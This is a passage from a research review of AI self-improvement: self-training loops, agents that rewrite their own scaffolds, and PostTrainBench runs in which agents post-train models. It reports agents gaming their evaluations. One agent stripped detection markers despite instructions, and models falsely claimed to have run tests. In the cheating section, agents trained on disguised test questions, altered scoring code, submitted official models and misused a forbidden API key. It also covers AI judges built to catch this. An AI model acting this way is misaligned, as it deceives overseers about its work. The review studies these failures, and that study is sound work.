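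Each round took about 74 hours on 32 data-centre processors. About two-fifths of that time went on repeated attempts to find out which tasks were suitable, and between a third and a half of the candidate tasks then went unused. In the second round the model made its tasks too hard, and the share used fell from 66% to 46% before recovering to 55%.

### Longer runs

SEAL's gains shrank after two rounds, and most of ClawLoop's shrank after three. *π-Play* (2026), which trained agents to search for information, found little improvement after the second of its three rounds. These runs were too short to show what happens after the plateau.

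In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) continued training for 15 rounds with each of six methods, including versions of STaR and Absolute Zero. Under all six, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. They give most detail for R-Zero, which counts the model's most common answer to its own question as correct. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at 43% in round 4 and had fallen to 29% by round 15.

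The researchers attribute the decline to repetition, and they measure it as follows. They train a very small language model on the data from one round. They then calculate how much harder it finds the next round's data to predict:

*C* = average prediction error on the new data − average prediction error on the old data

If *C* is close to zero, the new round contains little that was not in the last one. In all six runs, *C* fell below a warning level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping a run once *C* had stayed below that level for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule.

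A method can look stable simply because the experiment ends early. *R-Diverse* (2026) reported that its method, which keeps the generated problems varied, improved steadily over five rounds, while R-Zero was already declining. When Wang and colleagues ran R-Diverse for 15 rounds, it also declined.

The longest of these runs avoided a decline. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 200 rounds with a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses three copies of a model with 7 billion weights. The Solver attempts 3,323 fixed problems. For each unsolved one, the Conjecturer writes an easier related problem to help the Solver work up to it, and the Guide scores the new problem for relevance and clarity.

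By the end, the Solver had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-weight version of the model solved in four attempts at each. That comparison favours the small model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem over the 200 rounds. But Self-Guided Self-Play also beat ordinary reinforcement learning and repeated attempts without training, both of which used the same small model.

The Guide kept the problems useful. Without it, the Conjecturer learned to earn rewards with long, convoluted statements, and more than 80% of its problems eventually ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". The Solver could prove many of them, but they did not help it solve the original problems.

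Even with the Guide, progress slowed. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 67.1% of problems solved, compared with 65.5% without the Guide. Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest problems to require a Guide that also learns, because the kind of stepping stone that helps will change as the Solver improves.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that a loop plateaus when it produces more data without giving the model more to learn. They recommend adding outside material and enlarging the model as it improves. The plateaus do not give a value for *r*, the return on research effort, because these loops repeated the same method, whereas researchers can respond to a plateau by inventing a new one.

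### Whether the model forgets older skills

New training can overwrite what a model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues tested for it by updating SEAL on one passage after another and, after each update, asking the questions about earlier passages again. Scores on the earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. The researchers had added nothing to prevent forgetting.

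STaR avoids accumulating damage by returning to the original model in each round. Bailey and colleagues kept updating the same Solver, and its success rate on the fixed problems continued to rise, so it was not losing its earlier gains on them. Absolute Zero lowered the plain Qwen model's score on one coding benchmark by 1.9 points but raised its average score.

These tests mostly cover skills close to the ones in training. For instance, ClawLoop's three benchmarks all measure agent work, so they could not detect whether the model had become worse at translating or answering medical questions.

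### New ability or existing ability

A higher score does not prove that a model has learned to do something new. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. It then has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.95⁸). If training raises the success rate to 60%, the model is far more useful, but it could already solve the problem before training. Researchers therefore compare pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, with pass@8, the chance of at least one success in eight. If only pass@1 rises, the training has probably made existing ability more reliable.

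Several results suggest that self-training loops mainly bring out abilities the model already has. A model that trains on its own successful answers is learning from answers it could already produce. In Absolute Zero, practice on programming puzzles raised the Qwen coding model's mathematics score by 15.2 points but Llama's by only 3.4, which suggests that much of the gain depended on what the model had learned earlier.

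Wang and colleagues measured both rates for R-Zero. From round 2 to the peak in round 4, pass@1 rose by 1.4 points and pass@8 by 1.6, so the model may have become able to solve a slightly wider range of problems. By round 15, pass@8 had dropped from 75% to 56%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem had nearly halved. With too much training, the model lost solutions it could once find, much as rare facts disappear in model collapse.

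There is also evidence that models gain new abilities. Before training, GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of two-digit additions, even when given worked examples. After 16 rounds of STaR, it solved 89.5% of sums with up to five digits. Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost 10% of the 1,346 Lean problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. It had generated twice as many attempts by then, so extra computing may explain part of the difference, but the method had been making progress on these problems from the beginning.

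STaR used known answers and Self-Guided Self-Play used Lean's proof checker, so both loops had a source of information outside the model. SEAL's new facts came from passages that people supplied. This evidence suggests that self-training mostly makes a model more reliable at things it can already sometimes do, and that it can add ability when an outside source provides information the model could not have worked out alone.

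### What people still supplied

The systems differ in how much of the loop they hand over to the model.

| System | Source of the tasks | What checks the work | When the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | People | Known answers | When scores stop rising |
| SEAL | People | Score on supplied questions | After two rounds |
| Absolute Zero | The model, from one trivial example | Python | After a set number of steps |
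| ClawLoop | The model | Test programs that the model writes | After three rounds |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | People, plus stepping stones from the model | Lean | After about 200 rounds |

People designed the loop in every case, including the prompts, the reward formulas and the limits on difficulty. For example, Bailey and colleagues read the problems from a long trial run and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. They also used two OpenAI models, one to remove unprovable problems and one to write 2,048 examples that taught the Guide its answer format.

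ClawLoop leaves the most to the model, which writes both the tasks and the tests, but people decided what makes a test valid and which tasks are worth keeping. Wang and colleagues automated the decision to stop, but they chose the measure and the threshold. None of these systems could redesign its own training method when progress slowed.

The "zero" in Absolute Zero refers only to the final stage of training. The Qwen and Llama models it started from had already learned from enormous amounts of human writing and code.

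## Experiments in which an agent rewrites the software around its model

An agent can also improve without training, by editing the scaffold around its model. This is faster than changing the model's weights. Each round of ClawLoop's self-training took about three days, whereas an agent can add a sentence to its own instructions in seconds. Most of the time goes into testing whether the new version works better.

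Scaffold edits are also easy to reverse, because they are often a few readable lines that a person can inspect and delete. Deleting them does not undo what the agent did in the meantime, such as erasing a customer's files. After training, developers can restore an old file of weights, but they cannot easily remove one bad effect and keep the good ones. Agents built on closed models can also make scaffold edits, since doing so does not require access to the weights.

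How much a scaffold matters depends on the model and the task. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared seven scaffolds with ten models and found no scaffold that was best for all of them. One model's rate of fully completed tasks varied by 13.5 percentage points depending on the scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) found that on 50 command-line tasks, success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but the amount of text the model processed per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

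### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. The system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a command line and a file editor, and repeats five steps.

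1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent's test logs go to a language model, which proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and then more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

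After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which agents fix problems in real Python projects. The first agent had solved 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights stayed the same throughout.

The agents improved their own tools, for example by replacing an editor that rewrote whole files with one that could change a single passage. They also began to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best result. Part of the gain therefore came from using more computing power on each task.

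The researchers repeated the experiment with parts of the system removed. When the original agent made all the edits, scores rose at first and then levelled off, which suggests that the later agents were better editors. When the system kept only the latest agent, one bad edit made further progress harder. Keeping an archive of earlier agents avoided this problem. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored lower than their parents.

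A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred large fees for model access.

Some agents also gamed the measure used to score them. The model sometimes claimed to have run tests it had not run, and Zhang and colleagues tried using the system to correct this. Their scoring code used special markers to detect the false claims. One agent raised its score by removing the markers, although the researchers had told it not to change them. This is reward hacking by editing the scaffold, and it was possible because the agent could change code that the measure depended on. *Doc2Harness* (2026) describes another weakness of such tests, which is that a test that checks only the answer will not detect when an agent used resources without permission before answering correctly.

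Both benchmarks are now of little use for testing leading agents. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) lists scores of 75.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 71.9% on Polyglot for Claude Opus 4.6 in an ordinary scaffold. Using a newer model thus raised scores by more than the agent had in two weeks of editing itself. The relative gains from the 2025 experiment still show that the method worked on a weak scaffold, but not how much it would add to a good one.

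### Hyperagents: editing the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure for proposing new features, and the agents could not change it. As the agents got better at coding, they could still get better at improving themselves, because editing their own code is a coding task. Learning to review papers does not help an agent edit its code in the same way. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents, in one editable program.

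The new system did about as well at coding as the old one, raising its Polyglot score from 8.4% to 26.7%. It did better outside coding. After 100 rounds, its agents predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers with 71% accuracy, compared with 63% for an agent designed by people. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the rise came from fixing the format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine reached 59% after the researchers adapted it to the task by hand, and the difference from 71% was not statistically significant.

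The meta agents developed ways to keep track of their own experiments. One wrote a program to track scores across generations. Another kept notes on earlier attempts, including a warning that a recent change had made the paper reviewer accept almost every paper.

To test whether the editing itself had improved, the researchers moved evolved agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader.

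| What the researchers transferred | Median gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| The evolved task agent | 10 points |
| The evolved meta agent | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This is good evidence that an agent can learn a way of making improvements that works on a different kind of task. The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting grader again received a score of zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so a meta agent could have gained many points at once by fixing the format.

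The advantage also shrank with time. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing and ran the system for 200 rounds, it reached 64% when it started from the evolved agents and 61% when it started from the original one. That difference was not significant either, although the comparison could easily miss a modest effect with only five runs per method. Earlier experience clearly gave the system a head start, but it may not have raised its final score. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

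People still fixed the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Ren and colleagues describe another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which changes that rule by guiding its search with a measure of whole family lines of agents.

### Self-Harness: keeping only the edits that pass

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious loop, with no archive and only small edits. The same model does the tasks and proposes the edits.

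1. **Find weaknesses.** The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups its failures by cause.
2. **Propose changes.** The model suggests several different edits, each aimed at one kind of failure.
3. **Test for regressions.** The system tries each edit on the original tasks and on a second set that the model has not seen. An edit survives only if it raises the score on at least one set and lowers it on neither.

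The researchers tested three models on three benchmarks, and all nine combinations improved on both sets of tasks. The largest gain was for GLM-5 on AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks across several apps. Its overall success rate rose from 44% to 85%.

The edits addressed specific failures. MiniMax M2.5 tended to explore until it ran out of time, so its new instructions were to create the required file early and to change course after 50 tool messages. A Qwen model had reacted to editing errors by deleting the file it was supposed to deliver, so its revised software responded to a failed tool call with a reminder to create the missing file.

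The second set of tasks is a weaker test than it seems because its scores were also used to choose which edits to keep. If an edit has no effect and scores vary only by chance, it has about a one in four chance of not lowering the score on either set, so a system that tries many edits will keep some useless ones. Chance cannot plausibly explain a 41-point gain, but it could explain some of the small ones. GLM-5's improvement on the unseen SWE-bench tasks, for example, amounts to one extra success in 66 attempts.

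### Better scaffolds or just more attempts

Searching for a better scaffold means attempting the same tasks many times, and repeated attempts raise scores even if the scaffold never changes. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared scaffold editing with repeated attempts on equal budgets. They tested three models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts or five rounds of scaffold editing per task.

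The unedited scaffold solved 68.2% of the tasks in one attempt, and 72.3% when the model made five attempts and chose the one it thought best. With five rounds of editing, the scaffold solved 67.4%, slightly less than the unedited one did in a single attempt. When a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed its tests, the unedited scaffold solved 82.0% and the changing scaffold solved 79.0%.

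A good scaffold could still be worth building because an operator pays for it once, but pays for extra attempts on every task. The improvement has to carry over to new tasks, though, and Wang and colleagues found that it did so only to a limited extent. Their starting scaffold already solved more than two-thirds of the tasks, so it had less room to improve than those in Self-Harness or the Darwin Gödel Machine.

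Scaffold editing did much better in long, unfamiliar games. An agent that adapted its scaffold to each game scored 80% higher on ARC-AGI-3 than one that spent the same budget revising its play with a fixed scaffold. On another set of games, the advantage was 11%. These games give detailed feedback along the way, so an agent has more to learn from than a single pass-or-fail result.

### Measuring the skill on its own

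A strong model may score well because it is good at the tasks rather than at writing scaffolds. To separate the two skills, *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had each of nine models edit a scaffold that always ran the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each editor had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours, and could test its edits on 160 tasks. Its final scaffold was then tested on 448 new tasks.

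| Scaffold | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Edited by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Edited by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

The best editors nearly matched the human-built scaffolds overall, but most of their gain came from search. The starting scaffold had no dedicated web tools, so building some brought a large and fairly obvious improvement. The editors gained little on office work, which needs specialised procedures. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over people on general tasks was equivalent to two tasks out of 64, and the researchers ran the experiment only once. They also chose tasks on which better scaffolds tend to score higher, so gains on ordinary work may be smaller.

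Many editors found their best ideas early and then made harmful changes. Even GPT-5.6 Sol mostly added separate fixes for each kind of task and left basic planning and memory rudimentary. Its run cost more than $500 in model fees, while DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved a smaller gain for under $1. Neither figure includes the cost of running the tasks.

In *HarnessDev*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the task harder by giving six models a starting scaffold that scored zero. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, built scaffolds that averaged 67.8 when it ran them itself, compared with 86.2 for human-built ones. Its scaffolds scored slightly higher than the human-built ones on writing and clearly higher on machine-learning experiments, but far lower on web research.

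The models then spent ten rounds improving the scaffolds they had built. The researchers measured the gains on tasks the models could see and on hidden tasks, and tested the finished scaffolds with a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Editor | Visible tasks | Hidden tasks, same model | Hidden tasks, run by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +5.9 | +3.8 | −10.3 |
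| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +13.4 | +3.2 | −2.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +13.9 | +1.4 | −1.1 |

The editors with the largest gains on visible tasks had the smallest gains on hidden ones, which suggests that they overfitted their scaffolds to the visible tasks. When the edited scaffolds ran with Gemini, only Opus's edits still helped.

### Whether improvements carry over

The Darwin Gödel Machine reports more favourable results on transfer between models than HarnessDev. Its best SWE-bench agent, evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. The results probably differ because the Darwin Gödel Machine started with crude tools, and almost any model benefits from an editor that can change one passage without rewriting the whole file. HarnessDev's later edits refined scaffolds that already worked, and such refinements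 may suit the way one particular model behaves.

Transfer between tasks follows a similar pattern. The agent evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, but the one evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. In *Pistis Technical Report* (2026), an optimisation process improved a scaffold's score on new search tasks by 1.8 points. The improved scaffold also helped on three other search benchmarks without further changes, although all of them involved the same general kind of work.

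Changes to a model's weights and scaffold can interfere with each other, so the gains from improving both may not add up. In one run in *CoEvoBench* (2026), fine-tuning helped a model solve 5 more of 51 tasks. After a change to the scaffold, the fine-tuned model solved 4 fewer tasks than the original model. It led again, by 4 tasks, only after more extensive training.

### The limit set by fixed weights

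Huang and colleagues' results show that the weights still matter a great deal. They had GLM-5.2 edit scaffolds for three models, starting a new run for each.

| Model inside the scaffold | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 43.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 48.4 |

Editing the scaffold doubled the weakest model's score, but only to the level the next-weakest model reached with its starting scaffold. Earlier work cited in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that weaker models tend to depend more on their scaffolds. On the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 8% in one scaffold and 45% in another, compared with 49% and 54% for the stronger Opus 4.6, according to *Harbor Adapters*.

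Tools can raise the score a model is able to reach by supplying information and calculations that its weights lack. For example, the model can look up a fact it cannot recall, or run a program for arithmetic it does unreliably. But it still has to choose the right tool and recognise a good result. Once a scaffold supplies the obvious tools, further progress depends more on those judgements, which may explain why so many of these runs level off.

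### Whether better agents make better edits

In Evo-Bench, the two best editors were leading closed models and the worst was a small open-weight one. The order in between was less regular, with the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B scoring slightly higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code. The number of rounds an editor uses may matter as well as its skill, since GPT-5.6 Sol used all 20 while most editors stopped early.

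*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) emphasises that writing a good edit and benefiting from one are different abilities. In Evo-Bench, Qwen3.7-Max raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on general tasks by 11 points, but when it edited a scaffold for GLM-5.2, the score on the same tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9. An agent that gets better at its own job may therefore still be bad at choosing edits that help another model.

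Rising scores cannot show that improvement compounds, because an editor that never gets better can also produce a long series of gains. A direct test would freeze the editors from several points in one run, say rounds 0, 50, 100 and 150, and give each the same working but mediocre scaffold, the same budget and a set of new tasks. Improvement would be compounding if each later editor achieved more than the one before, across repeated runs, without simply using more attempts per task. If the gains from one editor to the next also grew, improvement would be speeding up. The transfer test in Hyperagents comes closest, but it compared only the original editors with selected later ones, and a formatting fault in the starting grader inflated the difference.

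## Tests of agents that run a whole post-training project

In the self-training experiments, people designed the training loop, and editing a scaffold doesn't change the model's weights. A broader test gives an agent a base model and a deadline, and lets it choose the data, the training method and when to stop. Post-training researchers at AI companies routinely do this kind of work. Recursive self-improvement would need the same skill, although in this test the agent trains a model other than itself.

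### PostTrainBench

Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026). It gives an agent a small base model, one skill to improve, a single H100 (a data-centre graphics processor) and ten hours. The benchmark uses four base models, with between 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and seven target skills, which makes 28 combinations. Leading agents attempt each combination three times.

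The agent gets no starter code, training data or recommended settings, and nobody answers its questions. It can search the web, download datasets and write any program. The instructions forbid it to train on the test questions, change the scoring program, or fine-tune any model except the one supplied. It may run the scoring program any number of times, so it can submit whichever version of its model happened to score best.

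### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Google's base model Gemma-3-4B to write short Python functions. The target benchmark was HumanEval, a set of programming problems whose solutions a computer can check.

1. **Setup.** Opus wrote a seven-item to-do list, checked the timer and the processor, and tested the untrained model on 20 problems. It solved none.
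2. **Data.** Opus searched the web for a public dataset of programming exercises and wrote a training script. The script discarded any exercise that contained one of more than 70 function names from HumanEval, to keep test questions out of the training data.
3. **A failed run.** Opus started training on 203,178 examples, with two passes through the data. After 5 hours and 43 minutes the run was 38% complete, with about nine hours still to go, and it hit a time limit.
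4. **A smaller run.** With less than four hours left, Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples and a single pass. This time training finished.
5. **A missing file.** The trained model would not load, because Gemma 3 also handles images and the software expected a settings file for them. Opus worked out the cause and downloaded the file. The model then solved 28.7% of 150 problems.
6. **A last attempt.** With 48 minutes left, Opus trained again on 30,000 examples with two passes, and the score rose to 37.3%. It saved that model and stopped after 9 hours and 20 minutes.

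The fees for using Opus came to $4.62 for the project. The agent diagnosed two different failures without help and carefully kept the test questions out of the training data. But it spent more than half its time on a run that could never have finished. The progress bar showed an estimated total of almost 15 hours, so a person watching it would probably have stopped the run early.

### How the scoring works

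The seven benchmarks have very different ranges, so a plain average would mean little. A useful way to compare them is by how much of the gap between the base model and the official model the agent closes. The official model is the version the base model's developer post-trained and released.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the four base models averaged 20.4%, GPT-5.2's trained models averaged 55.9%, and the official models averaged 87.0%. GPT-5.2 therefore closed about half the gap:

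(55.9 − 20.4) ÷ (87.0 − 20.4) = 35.5 ÷ 66.6 = 0.53

PostTrainBench reports a weighted average instead, but its weights apply the same idea. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to 1 ÷ (official score − base score), so closing the whole gap on any one benchmark adds 6.2 points to the total, however large the gap is. An agent that does nothing scores 7.5%, and one that matches the official models on every benchmark scores 51.1%.

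The highest score in March was 23.2%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The last column below follows from the other three.

| Benchmark | Base models | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official models | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
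| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |
| Weighted total | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36% |

Two benchmarks supplied 60% of the gain. On one of them, GPQA, Opus 4.6 only raised the base models to the level of random guessing, which is 25% on this multiple-choice test. The base models had scored far below that because they often failed to give an answer in the required format.

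Format also explains much of the rest. The benchmark tests base models in a conversational layout, although they have not learned to hold a conversation. When Rank and colleagues dropped the layout and showed the base models a few worked examples, the models scored 18.1% without training. Opus 4.6's lead over that figure came entirely from BFCL. On the other six benchmarks combined, the models it trained did slightly worse than untrained models with the better prompt. On GSM8K, the untrained models reached 45.0% with that prompt. Measured from that baseline, GPT-5.2 closed 26% of the gap rather than 53%.

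Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought getting close to 50% would take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or distillation from a stronger model.

### What agents do with ten hours

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined the records of 1,338 PostTrainBench runs and counted an experiment only if a command began to update a model's weights. By that standard, a third of the runs contained no experiments. The other 900 contained 5,111, an average of between five and six per run.

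Nearly all the agents that Rank and colleagues tested relied on supervised fine-tuning. The agents wrote up to ten versions of a training script, mostly changing the data and settings. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always after supervised fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used reinforcement learning in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. Later work also found that agents repair their code and train again but rarely reconsider their initial approach.

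The benchmark may encourage this. In *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning alone does well on existing tests, so those tests don't measure whether agents can engineer interactive reinforcement learning. Their benchmark has six tasks that build up to that skill.

Many agents also stopped early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex usually finished within two or three hours. One hour was enough to reach 10–12%. Opus 4.5 gained little after five hours, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to the limit. The researchers also tried allowing 20 hours, but abandoned that experiment because agents often quit before the tenth hour.

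### Beating an official model at one skill

In three cases an agent's model outscored the official one. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's version scored 67%. An agent raised SmolLM3-3B to 91% on the same benchmark, compared with 84% for the official model. An agent's version of Gemma scored 33% on GPQA, compared with 31% for the official version.

The BFCL results are real gains, but Google and the agent had different tasks. Google had to produce one model that could chat, reason, write code, use several languages and refuse dangerous requests. The agent's model only had to call functions in BFCL's format, and PostTrainBench does not check whether it can still do anything else. If an agent trains seven specialists, a user who wants all seven skills has to store seven models and choose one for each request. Combining the skills in one model is harder, because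 training for one skill can damage another.

These three cases are also the best of many. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged only 30.8% on BFCL, and its scores varied very widely between runs. The lead on GPQA is two points on a 448-question test, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### How agents cheated

Agents sometimes raised their scores by breaking the rules. In early trials, with simpler instructions, an OpenAI agent altered the scoring software, and a Claude agent downloaded an official model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues then wrote stricter rules and added a judge, a separate AI agent that reads the code from each run. Any run it flags gets the base model's score.

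Cheating continued under the stricter rules. In one round of audits, the judge found 23 cases of test material in training data, spread across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit to the test. Less obviously, Opus 4.6 copied test problems into a script for supposedly synthetic examples, in one case adding "_custom" to the function names but keeping the same logic and tests. It also looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and wrote training examples to match them.

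After its attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B produced only garbage, Kimi K2.5 submitted Qwen's official version instead. It acknowledged the substitution in a code comment.

In another case, the researchers gave agents a key to OpenAI's service because some benchmarks need an OpenAI model to grade the answers. They banned its use for anything else. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use the key to generate training data. Around the seventh hour, after several failed training runs, it used the key to do that. Long sessions exceed the amount of text that a model can read at once, and Rank and colleagues think the agent could no longer see the rule. If so, the agent did not knowingly break the rule, and a scaffold that repeats the rules might have prevented the violation.

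That explanation does not fit the disguised test questions, because renaming a copied function makes sense mainly as a way to avoid detection. All of this is evidence about what the agents tend to do, because nobody asked them to cheat, although the instruction to achieve the highest possible score gave them a reason to. Agents also often followed the rules when breaking them would have been easy. In one run, Claude noticed that the official Qwen model was good at calling functions, reread its instructions, and went back to the base model.

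Rank and colleagues' own results make it doubtful that more capable agents cheat more, as they suggest. They base this on Opus 4.6, which had both the highest score and the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags.

### How later versions judge the runs

The original judge saw only the code and checked whether the agent had trained on test data or used a forbidden model. It could miss rules broken outside the code, such as misuse of a key in a command. Version 1.1, released in July 2026, included changes intended to make cheating harder, and version 1.2 added separate rules for a judge that checks how agents use outside services. In *RSI-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) required their own runs to pass the benchmark's four judges, which examine the record of what an agent did.

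AI judges make mistakes, and long logs are hard to search. According to a report on the Chinese news site DoNews (杨, 2026, *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*), researchers at Meta tested how well models find cheating in the logs of 169 research runs. A typical log had more than a million characters and hundreds of commands, and usually only one command involved cheating. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 65 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missed cheating and false alarms. All but one of the other models scored below 53. The models had to name the exact command, which is harder than deciding whether a run broke the rules, and the researchers had planted the cheating in 128 of the logs. PostTrainBench's judges may therefore do better than these figures suggest, but they probably still miss some cheating.

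Another protection is to score the final model on questions the agent has never seen, so the agent gains nothing by memorising the questions used for feedback. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026) does this for a model with 30 billion weights that handles text, images, audio and video. Agents have 24 hours on eight processors and get feedback from a separate set of questions. The benchmark also resets flagged runs to the starting model's score, but its reported audit covers only one run in three.

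Undetected cheating matters more if companies act on the results. A company that looked only at the final score would wrongly believe its new model had a skill. If that model then trained the next one, the error would carry over.

### Scores since March 2026

Scores had risen quickly before Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) reached 9.9%, and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reached 17.1%. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9% for the best agent.

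Version 1.1 kept the same reference points of 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official ones. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists results from the version 1.1 leaderboard, including 28.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 32.0% for Kimi K3 and 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. In the paper's own tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 36.4%, which closes about two-thirds of the gap between the base and official models. These scores are well above the 18.1% that a better prompt achieves, so the agents did more than fix the format.

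In November, Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly led version 1.2 with 43.8%. That score is not directly comparable with 23.2% or 51.1%, because version 1.2 has six target skills and the original had seven, which changes the weights and therefore the score that would match the official models. The rules on cheating also differ between versions, so the same run might keep its score under one version and lose it under another.

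Agents tested on the same version may still use different methods to get their scores. The rules allow distillation, in which an agent downloads a larger model and uses it as a teacher. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in 10 of its 28 runs and GLM-5.2 in 2, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. Most of DeepSeek's cases were in creative writing and health advice, where another model grades the answers and good training examples are hard to find. Distillation is a legitimate method that companies also use, but it shows more about an agent's ability to copy a strong model than about its ability to build one.

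### What written guidance adds

AutoTrainess is a scaffold that turns advice from people into step-by-step procedures for planning, preparing data, training, testing and keeping records. With it, GPT-5.4's score on PostTrainBench rose from 23.2 to 26.9, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 12.1 to 19.6. GPT-5.4's gain of 3.7 points is not much larger than the standard deviation of its March runs, which was 2.4 points. DeepSeek's gain is more convincing, and fits the earlier finding that weaker models depend more on their scaffolds.

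Gao and colleagues added more advice about recurring mistakes, then compared 100 runs with it to 100 without. Runs that used too little training data fell from 22 to 3, and runs that failed to deliver a model fell from 4 to none. The advice was less effective against a subtler fault, not teaching the model when to stop writing, which fell from 23 cases to 14. The average number of training attempts per run dropped from 11.9 to 9.3, while slightly more of them improved the score.

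AutoTrainess's guidance did not make up for missing skill in the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which completed a training run in only 15 of the 28 combinations.

Guidance may hinder the strongest agents. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system whose earlier versions required agents to fill in a form for each training recipe and get approval for each experiment. They removed these requirements after concluding that they held strong agents back more than they helped. That conclusion is based on their experience with the system, as they did not publish a controlled comparison.

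### A four-day campaign

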